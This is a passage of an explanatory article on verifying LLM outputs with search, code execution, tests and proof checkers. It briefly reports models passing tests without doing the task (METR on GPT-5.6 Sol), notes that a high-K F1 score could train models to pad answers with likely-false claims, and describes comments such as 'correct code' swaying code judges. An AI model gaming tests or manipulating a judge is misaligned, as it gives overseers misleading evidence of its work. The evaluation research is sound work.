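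A judge that accepted every response would have the highest accuracy, so Cheng and colleagues chose judges by their average F1 for good and bad responses. The chosen judges still make so many mistakes that a candidate with no unsupported statements would score only about 78%. This estimate is rough because the error rates probably differ between candidates, but it suggests that scores in the mid-seventies may be close to the highest possible with these judges.

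Gemini 2.5 Pro led the December 2025 results with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on questions answered from memory but scored 5 points lower on grounding, so a model with better recall doesn't necessarily keep to a document better. In a March 2026 newsletter, Doroshenko put GPT-5.2 first with 76.17%. Both sets of results predate the frontier models of autumn 2026.

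### Searching for evidence, step by step

When the prompt contains no document, the usual method is to split the answer into claims and look up each one. Min and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which uses Google Search instead. SAFE also rewrites claims to stand alone and filters out irrelevant ones.

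A candidate might write this short biography:

> J. Edgar Hoover was born in 1895 in Washington, D.C., the capital of the United States. He became director of the Bureau of Investigation in 1924 and kept the job until he retired in 1972.

A pipeline like SAFE would handle it as follows:

1. Split the text into claims that each contain one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse. Min and colleagues found an average of 4.4 claims per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.
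2. Reword each claim so that it stands alone. "He retired in 1972" becomes "J. Edgar Hoover retired in 1972".
3. Drop claims that don't help answer the request, such as the one about the capital of the United States.
4. Write a search query for each remaining claim, for example "J. Edgar Hoover end of term as FBI director".
5. Read the results and search again if necessary. SAFE makes five searches per claim by default.
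6. Label each claim as supported or unsupported.
7. Combine the labels into a score.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hoover was born in 1895 | Born on 1 January 1895 | Supported |
| Hoover was born in Washington, D.C. | Born in Washington, D.C. | Supported |
| Washington, D.C., is the capital of the United States | Not checked | Dropped |
| Hoover became director of the Bureau of Investigation in 1924 | Appointed in 1924 | Supported |
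| Hoover directed the agency until 1972 | In office until May 1972 | Supported |
| Hoover retired in 1972 | Died in office | Unsupported |

Four of the five remaining claims have support, so the biography's precision is 0.8.

### How much retrieval helps and what it costs

Min and colleagues had people check biographies written by three candidates against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. They then used ChatGPT as the judge, with and without passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of claims that each method counted as supported.

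| Candidate | People | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT judged from memory, it overestimated the factual accuracy of its own biographies by 32 points and ranked itself above PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. Giving it retrieved passages corrected the ranking and removed most of the overestimate.

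The paper's best-known result, an error of less than 2%, is the error in a candidate's overall score when the best version of the judge is used for each candidate. A smaller LLaMA judge, combined with a statistical check of each word, estimated the overall scores of InstructGPT and ChatGPT more closely than the ChatGPT judge did, but the ChatGPT judge was better at judging single claims. The LLaMA judge made errors in both directions, which largely cancelled out, while the ChatGPT judge mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims. A method that ranks candidates well can therefore be poor at finding the false sentences in one report.

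Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested FActScore, SAFE and their own method, BAFE, on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access labelled each claim, and the majority label counted as the truth.

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
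| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore's agreement is low partly because it checks whether a single Wikipedia page supports a claim, while the people in this test could look anywhere. SAFE could run faster in practice, since the researchers ran its steps one after another.

BAFE first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites it to stand alone and runs one Google search. Checking the page first avoids most of the searches, and Zhao and colleagues think that it also improves accuracy, because a whole page gives more context than the short extracts in search results. But BAFE searches only for rejected claims, so the search can correct the rejection of a true claim but not the acceptance of a false one. In a test on biographies run by BAFE's own developers, it led SAFE by about 38 claims.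 This is good evidence that five searches aren't always better than one, but weaker evidence that BAFE would beat SAFE on other subjects.

Google Search may not be essential either. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced it in SAFE with a program that retrieves passages from Wikipedia, to save money. The new version's counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones, but the two methods could still have rejected different claims.

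### Precision, recall and the choice of K

Scoring by precision alone favours short, cautious answers. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They attribute the drop mainly to the model running out of facts it can produce reliably. The short biographies score higher, although the long ones contain many more correct facts.

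A common remedy is to add recall, which measures how much correct information an answer contains. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims, $U$ the number of unsupported claims, and $K$ the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+U}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With 15 supported claims, 5 unsupported claims and $K = 30$, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5 and $F_1$ is 0.6.

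The choice of $K$ can decide which answer wins. The table compares that answer with a longer, less accurate one.

| K | 15 supported, 5 unsupported | 60 supported, 40 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

*FactAlign* uses $K = 100$ and prompts the candidates to give as many details and examples as possible. These choices make sense for testing how much a model knows, but they would be a poor standard for a product whose users want three paragraphs.

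A high $K$ also rewards guessing. As long as $S$ is below $K$, the score simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2S}{S + U + K}.$$

Each extra claim adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is supported, 2 to the numerator. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current $F_1$. This threshold is 30% at a score of 0.6 and 12.5% at a score of 0.25. A model trained on this score could learn to pad its answers with claims that are probably false. Once $S$ reaches $K$, more claims help only if they are more likely to be supported than the answer's existing claims are on average. It is therefore safer to set $K$ near the number of facts that a good answer would contain, and to report precision separately.

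Recall in this formula also doesn't depend on which facts the answer includes. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Adding twenty facts about her childhood would raise its recall without supplying the missing information. Checking the biography against a list of essential facts would reveal the omission. Cheng and colleagues use human-written lists of this kind in a related benchmark of questions about images.

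### Looking up documentation for code

Judges can also search for technical facts. A candidate that solves a coding task may claim, when explaining its reasoning, that a library function returns a sorted copy of a list. A judge that doesn't know the function can check its documentation. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERA, a judge that uses GPT-4o-mini, decides when to search the web, and grades the reasoning from 1 to 10. A second model call lowers the score if the task is ambiguous and the candidate's reasoning handles the ambiguity badly.

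The researchers then had the judge grade the same reasoning without checking claims against outside evidence. The table shows the probability that correct reasoning scores higher than incorrect reasoning, so 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Examples | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (CoderEval) | 230 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Writing code (SWE-bench) | 111 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Summarising code | 139 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
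| Detecting bugs | 252 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Search helped on every task. Without it, the judge did no better than chance on SWE-bench, but that set contains only 21 examples of correct reasoning, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A stronger judge would need to look up less of the documentation, so it might gain less from search. Even with search, VERA's scores are modest. Documentation also can't show whether a finished program runs.

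Li and colleagues also analysed 1,069 wrong verdicts from three earlier evaluators, none of which could search. Of these verdicts, 66% gave incorrect reasoning a high score, rising to 85% among those where missing evidence played a part. GPT-5.2 identified the causes of the errors, and people confirmed 61 of the 65 cases they checked.

### Errors from splitting the answer

The score for the same text can change with how the pipeline splits it into claims. In the Hoover biography, a splitter could leave "kept the job until he retired in 1972" as one claim, which would fail because Hoover died in office. Precision would then be 3 out of 4, or 0.75. If the splitter instead added a trivial claim, such as "Hoover was a director", precision would rise to 5 out of 6, or 0.83. FActScore gives every claim equal weight, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version. All candidates should therefore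 go through the same splitter, and someone should read a sample of the claims.

Splitting can also remove information that the judge needs. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it refers to. FActScore has no rewriting step to prevent this.

The filter for irrelevant claims can also cause errors. Zhao and colleagues left it out of BAFE because it had wrongly removed relevant claims in earlier research, and because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in current models' responses. The filter was more useful in 2023, when Min and colleagues' annotators marked roughly 8% to 15% of claims as irrelevant.

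### Missing, outdated and conflicting pages

A search can miss relevant evidence. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty contains the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked the claim unsupported because it checked only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, which doesn't mention this, although the film's page does. Zhao and colleagues consider such gaps the main reason for FActScore's low agreement with people.

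An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI that their annotators had labelled unsupported. For 13 of them, a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted the claim. For another 7, the annotators found no mention of something they expected Wikipedia to include if it were true. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities, which could easily be true without appearing on his page. The annotators had mislabelled 3 more, typically because the fact wasn't on the subject's own page. The other 7 were subjective, irrelevant or affected by an error in Wikipedia.

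It is better to use three labels: supported, contradicted and not found. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, of which 15 are supported, 2 are contradicted and 3 are not found. The missing evidence leaves precision somewhere between 0.75, if all 3 are false, and 0.90, if all 3 are true. Not finding a claim is stronger evidence against it when the source should be complete. For example, if a film doesn't appear in an actor's full filmography, that is a good reason to doubt that the actor was in it.

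Outdated pages are harder to assess because benchmark designers tend to avoid questions whose answers change. For their search benchmark, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers seemed unlikely to change within five years, and they acknowledge that their benchmarks don't cover fast-changing information. The biographies used to test FActScore, SAFE and BAFE also consist largely of settled facts. The agreement figures therefore provide little evidence of how well these methods would check a current price or drug dose. For such claims, the judge should know the date for which the claim must be true and check each page's date.

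Sources can also contradict each other or themselves. In Wikipedia's material on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala, a table listed one award for his debut as a director, but a sentence credited him with several. Min and colleagues designed FActScore on the assumption that sources don't conflict, and they advise against using it where conflicts are common. If two reliable sources disagree, a judge should report the conflict instead of choosing the source it read first.

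More search results don't always help. Zhao and colleagues saw many duplicates among SAFE's results and suspect that the extra text distracted the judge. Duplicates can also look like independent confirmation, so the judge should count separate sources, not results. A citation in the candidate's answer doesn't prove the claim it accompanies. In Min and colleagues' data, PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. The judge needs to open the cited page before giving credit for the citation.

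### Evidence that the judge reads from memory

A judge can find the right passage and still base its verdict on what it learned in training, as GPT-4o often did with swapped references. The sentence prompt in FACTS Grounding instructs the judge not to use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", but a similar instruction only partly fixed the problem in GPT-4o. You et al. warn that a judge without the necessary evidence may also penalise a valid approach simply because it is unfamiliar.

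The high false acceptance rates on FACTS Grounding don't show how much of the problem is due to memory, because a judge that reads carelessly makes the same mistakes. To separate the two causes, a developer can change a fact in the passage, such as moving Hoover's appointment from 1924 to 1926, and ask whether the passage supports the claim that he became director in 1924. A judge that says yes, and also accepts the claim when the passage gives no date, is probably relying on memory. If it notices the changed date but misses errors in unfamiliar facts, careless reading is more likely.

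Having the judge quote the sentence that supports each claim makes its verdicts easier to check. A program can confirm that the sentence appears in the document, which catches invented quotations. A person or a second judge still has to decide whether the sentence supports the claim, but they can do that without reading the whole document.

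## Running code to check programs and calculations

A judge can learn from documentation what a library function does, but not whether a particular program works. The function below is meant to count the prime numbers up to a limit.

```python
def count_primes(limit):
    count = 0
    for n in range(2, limit + 1):
        if all(n % d != 0 for d in range(1, int(n ** 0.5) + 1)):
            count += 1
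    return count
```

The function tries divisors starting from 1, and every whole number is divisible by 1, so it never counts any primes. With a limit of 300 it returns 0 instead of 62. A judge could easily accept the code because it looks reasonable. Finding the bug by reading requires working through the loop step by step, but running the function once reveals it. An execution check uses the output of a program, a test or a calculation as evidence for the grade.

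### Judging a program by reading it

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* that early studies of judges for code had promising results, but the judges struggled with more complex programs. They tested eight models as judges on 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, written by people or by the same eight models. The judges saw a description of the task and one candidate function, without tests or a reference. The researchers then ran each function against its tests to check the verdicts.

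GPT-4-turbo was the best judge. On Java, it accepted 50% of the wrong methods and rejected 28% of the correct ones, for a kappa of 0.21. It was stricter on Python, where it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones, for a kappa of 0.10. Changing the prompt made little difference. The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, barely distinguished correct code from wrong code, accepting 82% of the correct Java methods and 79% of the wrong ones. In a sample of the errors, the researchers found that some judges had rejected working code because it was slow, although they had not been asked to judge speed.

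A judge that reads code can also react to features that have no effect when the program runs. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five languages from a programming contest for beginners. They removed all the comments, then made six kinds of change that didn't alter what the programs did. The table shows how the changes to the Python programs affected two judges that reasoned step by step before giving a verdict.

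| Change to the program | GPT-4o, false acceptance | GPT-4o, false rejection | Llama 3.1 70B, false acceptance | Llama 3.1 70B, false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 15% | 17% | 51% |
| Comment "correct code" | 49% | 8% | 42% | 17% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 39% | 15% | 17% | 54% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 29% | 20% | 15% | 51% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 18% | 40% | 7% | 76% |
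| Random 24-letter variable names | 45% | 13% | 18% | 50% |
| An extra function that is never used | 33% | 22% | 17% | 56% |

Adding the comment "correct code" more than doubled the share of wrong programs that Llama accepted. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges, but adding eight did, raising the share of wrong programs that another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted from 37% to 53%. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Comments that misdescribed the task changed GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 points across the languages, compared with 16.1 points for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

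Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write test cases, but not run them, before giving its verdict. Its accuracy on the unchanged programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, and the comment "correct code" still made it more lenient. A judge that writes a test without running it still has to predict the output, which is the same difficult task as before.

These judges date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones are probably better. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues) compared 26 judges on grading code, code repairs and tests, and recent reasoning models did significantly better than the others. It is an open question whether the judges of autumn 2026 still react to misleading comments. A developer can test this with little effort by adding the comment "correct code" to 50 wrong programs and counting how many verdicts change. If a judge has to check correctness by reading code, a program can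 remove the comments first.

### How an execution check works

Most execution checks of a program follow the same steps.

1. Fix the environment. Every candidate should run with the same operating system, language version and libraries. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, some tests could fail just because of the operating system or the Python version.
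2. Isolate the program. It should run in a container or virtual machine with no network access, no passwords and no way to change the tests or the recorded result. The grader deletes the environment afterwards, so one candidate's files can't affect the next.
3. Run two controls. A known correct solution should pass, and an empty one should fail. If either control gives the wrong result, fix the tests before grading anyone.
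4. Run the tests with limits on time and memory. No general method can tell a very slow program from one that will never finish, so the grader needs a cut-off. If a known solution takes 0.4 seconds, a limit of 4 seconds leaves room for slower but acceptable methods.
5. Record the type of result. Wrong output, a crash and a time-out are usually faults in the program. A missing library may be a fault in the environment, in which case the grader should repair it and run the tests again.
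6. Turn the results into a grade. For a bug fix in SWE-bench, some tests fail before the repair and should pass after it. Others pass before the repair and should still pass, which shows that the repair broke nothing else. The candidate never sees the tests, and its repair counts only if all of them pass.

### What a pass proves

A program that passes its tests gave the expected output on the inputs in those tests. How much this implies about other inputs depends on how rare the remaining bugs are. If a bug shows on a share $p$ of inputs and the grader draws $n$ inputs at random, the probability that at least one of them reveals the bug is

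$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If a bug appears on 2% of inputs, 50 random tests will find it with probability 0.64 and 200 tests with probability 0.98. By the same formula, if a program passes $n$ random tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Passing 200 tests therefore gives an upper bound of about 1.5% at that confidence, as long as the test inputs resemble what users will enter and the expected outputs are right.

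Random inputs are an inefficient way to test rare cases that a person can predict. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The function fails in 3 years out of every 400, or 0.75%. Testing 50 random years would reveal the bug with probability 0.31, and testing 200 would reveal it with probability 0.78. Testing the year 1900 always reveals it. It therefore makes sense to combine random inputs with chosen ones, such as an empty list, a negative number, a repeated value or the largest input that the task allows.

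Test sets often miss bugs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that test sets designed around the errors of language models miss bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of writing tests for complex boundary conditions and interactions. Programming contest sites have larger and more carefully prepared test sets, but these are often private.

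A model can also pass tests without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted such runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

### Who writes the tests

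Tests written by people are usually the best evidence, but they also need checking. Before Crupi and colleagues used CoderEval, a published benchmark with 230 Java and 230 Python problems, they ran simple controls on its tests. This is how many problems they had to remove:

| Fault in the tests | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own solution fails | 20 | 39 |
| An empty function passes | 9 | 0 |
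| A function that only returns a fixed value, such as 0, passes | 17 | 1 |
| Total | 46 of 230 | 40 of 230 |

The controls removed nearly a fifth of the benchmark without anyone having to solve a problem. But they catch only the worst faults, so a test set that rejects an empty function may still accept a program with a subtle bug.

A model can write tests when none exist, but each test needs an input and the expected output, and the model can easily get the output wrong. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote correct tests less often than it wrote correct programs for the same problems. Step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over several attempts made the tests more accurate, but not accurate enough to form an ideal test set.

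When a model writes the tests, even a low error rate per test can lead to many correct programs being rejected. If the model gets the expected output right 95% of the time and writes ten tests with independent errors, all ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Requiring a program to pass every test would then reject a correct program about 40% of the time. Ranking several candidates by how many tests they pass is less affected by faulty tests, since a faulty test usually counts against every correct candidate equally.

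*Scoring Verifiers* (2025) measured how well this kind of ranking works. Ten model-written tests per problem ranked the best solution first 79.1% of the time on one benchmark and 71.4% on another. Models that solved more of the problems also tended to write better tests, so model-written tests are least reliable on the problems that a judge can't solve. For example, a judge that treats every fourth year as a leap year will expect `True` for 1900, so its test will reject the correct function and accept the faulty one, just as a wrong self-generated reference would.

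A third option is predicted correctness, in which a judge reads the program and estimates the probability that it is right, without running it. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, a 2026 workshop paper, compared this with model-written tests. Both methods struggled on harder problems, but combining them consistently worked better than using either alone. The paper also found that a model produced more accurate and more varied tests when it wrote them one after another, with the earlier ones in view, than when it wrote each one separately.

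Judging a program by reading it can work about as well as running good tests for some purposes. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compared filters for selecting programs to train a model on. A judge's verdicts worked about as well as a structured test suite and consistently better than a minimal one. But training can tolerate some bad examples, and a strict or brittle test suite rejects many good ones. The result therefore doesn't show that the judge was right about individual programs, as a grader needs to be.

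Developers can often test a program without asking a model for expected outputs. For many tasks, a slow but simple program can compute them. For others, a test can check properties that every correct output must have. For example, a sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the original. The test must check both conditions, because a function that always returns an empty list would pass a test of order alone.

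In pairwise grading, the grader can run both programs on thousands of random inputs and look for one where the outputs differ. If the task allows only one correct output, at least one program must be wrong on that input. Someone then has to solve only that case to learn which program is wrong, or whether both are. If the outputs never differ, both programs may be right, or they may share a bug.

A developer can also turn an LLM judge's criticism into a test. If the judge reports that a leap-year function mishandles century years, the developer can ask the judge for an input that should make the function fail and for the expected output. Running the function on 1900 shows what it returns, and a person then only has to check whether 1900 was a leap year. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) trains models to write tests that expose faulty code in this way.

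### Tests that reject correct programs

Most of the faults described so far let wrong programs pass. Tests can also reject programs that meet all of the task's requirements, and this was a serious problem in two of the most widely used coding benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems.

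The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required a particular implementation. In one task, the solution must make the code checker pylint produce diagrams that show Python type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the task. A correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests can check it.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the task description. For instance, a task for the algebra library SymPy describes one bug in a function that solves equations such as $x^5 \equiv a \pmod{17}$. The original repair fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

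OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task.

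| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Faulty tasks found | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole set | 16% | 27% to 34% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro are faulty. The well-known figure of 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified covers only problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests were especially likely. The audit did not check the other 362 problems, so the share for the whole set is known only to be at least 16%.

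Some tasks in SWE-Bench Pro have the opposite fault, low test coverage, which can let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents put it at 4.1%. Tests in real projects are prone to both kinds of error because developers wrote them to confirm one specific change, not to grade every possible solution.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests may explain some of these passes, and a model may sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the rest of the project. It may also have seen the solution in training. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify.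 GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the project release that had added the parameter.

A few precautions can help prevent tests from rejecting correct programs. The task description should state everything the tests check, including any required names. Before the tests are used for grading, several correct programs written in different ways should pass them. If strong candidates all fail the same test, someone should read the test before blaming the candidates. An import error for a name that the task never mentions points to a faulty test, while a wrong total points to a faulty program.

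### Checking a calculation without an answer key

Code can also check a calculation, even if nobody knows the right answer in advance. The main checks find different errors, so using more than one often helps.

| Check | Errors it finds | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute each step | Arithmetic slips | A misreading of the question |
| Put the solution back into the equation | A value that doesn't solve it | Other solutions that the answer leaves out |
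| List all small cases | A formula that fails for small numbers | A formula that fails only for larger ones |
| Count with a program | A wrong number of words or letters | Disagreement about what counts as a word |

The program should recompute each step from the numbers the candidate wrote, even if an earlier step is wrong. In the bookshop example, a candidate might write 3 × $30 = $105 and then add 100 + 105 + 90 to get $295. The addition is right, so the multiplication is the only faulty step. A candidate that calculated the cost of three philosophy books instead of two would pass every step, because its arithmetic is correct.

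Checking a solution by substitution is quick even when finding it is hard. Squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x leads to the possible solutions 3 and −2. Substituting −2 into the left side gives √4, which is 2, not −2, so only 3 is correct. But substitution alone can't show that a list of solutions is complete. An answer to x² = 9 that lists only 3 would pass the check, although −3 is also a solution.

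If the possible values are few, a program can try them all. In the SymPy bug, the function returned no solution to x⁵ ≡ 289 (mod 17), where x can be any whole number from 0 to 16. One line of code can try all 17 values and find x = 0. Mathematical software can itself be wrong, so an important result is worth checking with a second method.

Counting problems suit this approach well. Consider the question: "In how many ways can you choose 3 seats from a row of 10 so that no two are next to each other?" A candidate answers 56, and the judge isn't sure. This program lists every choice of three seats and counts those with a gap between neighbours:

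```python
from itertools import combinations

count = 0
for a, b, c in combinations(range(10), 3):
    if b - a > 1 and c - b > 1:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

The program prints 56, so the answer is right. At a round table, the first and last seats would also be neighbours, so the program would need another condition to exclude that pair. The correct answer would then be 50. If the judge misreads the question and writes the wrong program, it will get a precise answer to a different question.

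A candidate may also give a general formula, such as "the number of ways to choose $k$ seats from a row of $n$ with no two adjacent is $\binom{n-2}{k}$", where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $m$. This formula is right for every row length when $k = 3$. For example, it gives 56 for 3 seats out of 10. But for 2 seats out of 4 it gives 1, and there are 3 ways. The correct formula is $\binom{n-k+1}{k}$. The checking program should vary every quantity in the formula, because varying only the row length while keeping $k = 3$ would never reveal the mistake.

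Testing a formula on small cases can show that it is wrong, but can't prove that it holds in every case. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A candidate answer containing the claim that this formula always gives primes would pass the first 40 checks.

Counting words or letters is the simplest of these checks, and an LLM judge should almost never do it by reading. Language models process text in tokens, which often contain several letters, so they don't receive each letter separately. A program counts exactly, but the developer still has to choose the counting rule. A program that splits text at spaces counts "well-known" as one word, while another rule might count it as two. That difference can decide the grade when a response is close to a 200-word limit.

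### Proof checkers

A general formula needs a proof, which a proof checker can confirm. Lean, a widely used proof checker, has its own formal language for writing definitions, the statement to prove and the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and assumptions, however long or unreadable the proof is.

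Lean can process a file without errors even when the file doesn't fully prove the result. An author can leave a gap in the proof by writing `sorry`, which triggers only a warning, or add an assumption that makes the result easy to prove. A grader should therefore have Lean list every assumption behind the final result and reject any that the task doesn't allow. A bug in Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, could in theory let a false one through, but the kernel's small size makes bugs easier to find.

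A larger risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. A candidate could prove in Lean that `Nat.choose 8 3 = 56`, but someone still has to justify counting the choices of seats as $\binom{8}{3}$, which is right for a row and wrong for a round table. Definitions can also change the meaning of a statement copied directly from a textbook. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it gives 0 whenever the ordinary result would be negative, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

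Checking that the formal statement matches the original question is easier than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter. A person who knows the subject can read them and compare them with the question. Testing the formal statement on simple cases with known answers also helps. An LLM judge can help compare the meanings, but it can make the same errors as any other LLM judge.

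OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that an unreleased model produced on long-standing problems. OpenAI also released formal versions in Lean 4 (Willison, 2026). Anyone can run Lean on those files to check the proofs, but mathematicians still have to compare each formal statement with the original problem.

Lean also can't determine whether a result is new. OpenAI initially said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Grading originality requires a literature search as well as a proof check.

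People are still the main check on proofs written only in ordinary mathematical language. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions by specialists in different fields. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. An LLM judge can point out suspicious steps in such a proof, but its approval is much weaker evidence than a formal proof of the right statement.

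### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Tests and numerical checks check only results, and a candidate can reach the right result by a wrong method. A pupil might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which gives the correct answer of 1/4, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. Two mistakes can also cancel out, and a candidate can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question.

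If someone only needs the result, a sound check of the result is enough. The reasoning matters when people will reuse the method or learn from the explanation, or when the text will train another model. One way to test a method is to apply it to a new problem whose answer is known, as with 12/24. For a program, this means running more tests, but somebody has to check the steps of a written explanation.

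Li and colleagues, whose judge VERA searches documentation, had human labels of whether reasoning was correct for several coding tasks. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was correct in only 70 of 230 tasks from CoderEval and 21 of 111 from SWE-bench. We therefore can't assume that a model's reasoning is sound, although these counts don't measure how often faulty reasoning led to working code.

Li and colleagues' analysis of earlier evaluators also shows how difficult it is to combine checks of separate steps into one grade. One evaluator, CaSE, averaged the step scores, so a solution with nine correct steps and one fatal error would still score 0.9. Another, ReCEval, used the lowest score, so one misjudged step could give a sound solution a low grade. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of being wrongly rejected, a sound solution passes only about 60% of the time. Three quarters of the errors they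 traced to combining scores were low grades for correct reasoning.

Checking the calculations with a program reduces this problem, because the program makes very few errors on them. The judge then has fewer steps to assess by reading, such as the candidate's choice of formula. If the judge rejects one of those steps, it should state the reason, so that a person or a second check can confirm the fault before it decides the grade.

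## Deciding when a judge should use a tool, and training it to do so

A developer who grades only programs can run tests on every answer. Choosing a tool is harder for a mixed set, which may contain a biography, a calculation and a birthday poem. Searching the web or running code takes time and money, and it can turn a right verdict into a wrong one. The developer can write rules for when the judge should use a tool, or train the judge to decide.

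Judges with tools go back to 2023, when researchers introduced Themis, a reward model that could call a code interpreter and a web search. Themis needs a modified architecture and special training, so developers can't add its method to a closed model such as GPT-4o. It has also done badly in other researchers' tests. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) measured its accuracy at 48.0% to 49.5% on several sets of paired answers, where guessing gives 50%. They say their set-up may have been at fault. Themis's code tool also expects tests for each item, which ordinary pairs of answers don't include. In a later comparison by You and colleagues, Themis scored between 50.2% and 52.0% on three benchmarks.

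### A judge with fixed rules for using tools

Findeis and colleagues built a system that puts tools around an ordinary judge, so it works with closed models. The system compares two answers and has four parts.

1. Domain assessment: a model answers set questions about each answer, such as whether it involves arithmetic that may benefit from careful checking. If so, the system selects the matching tool.
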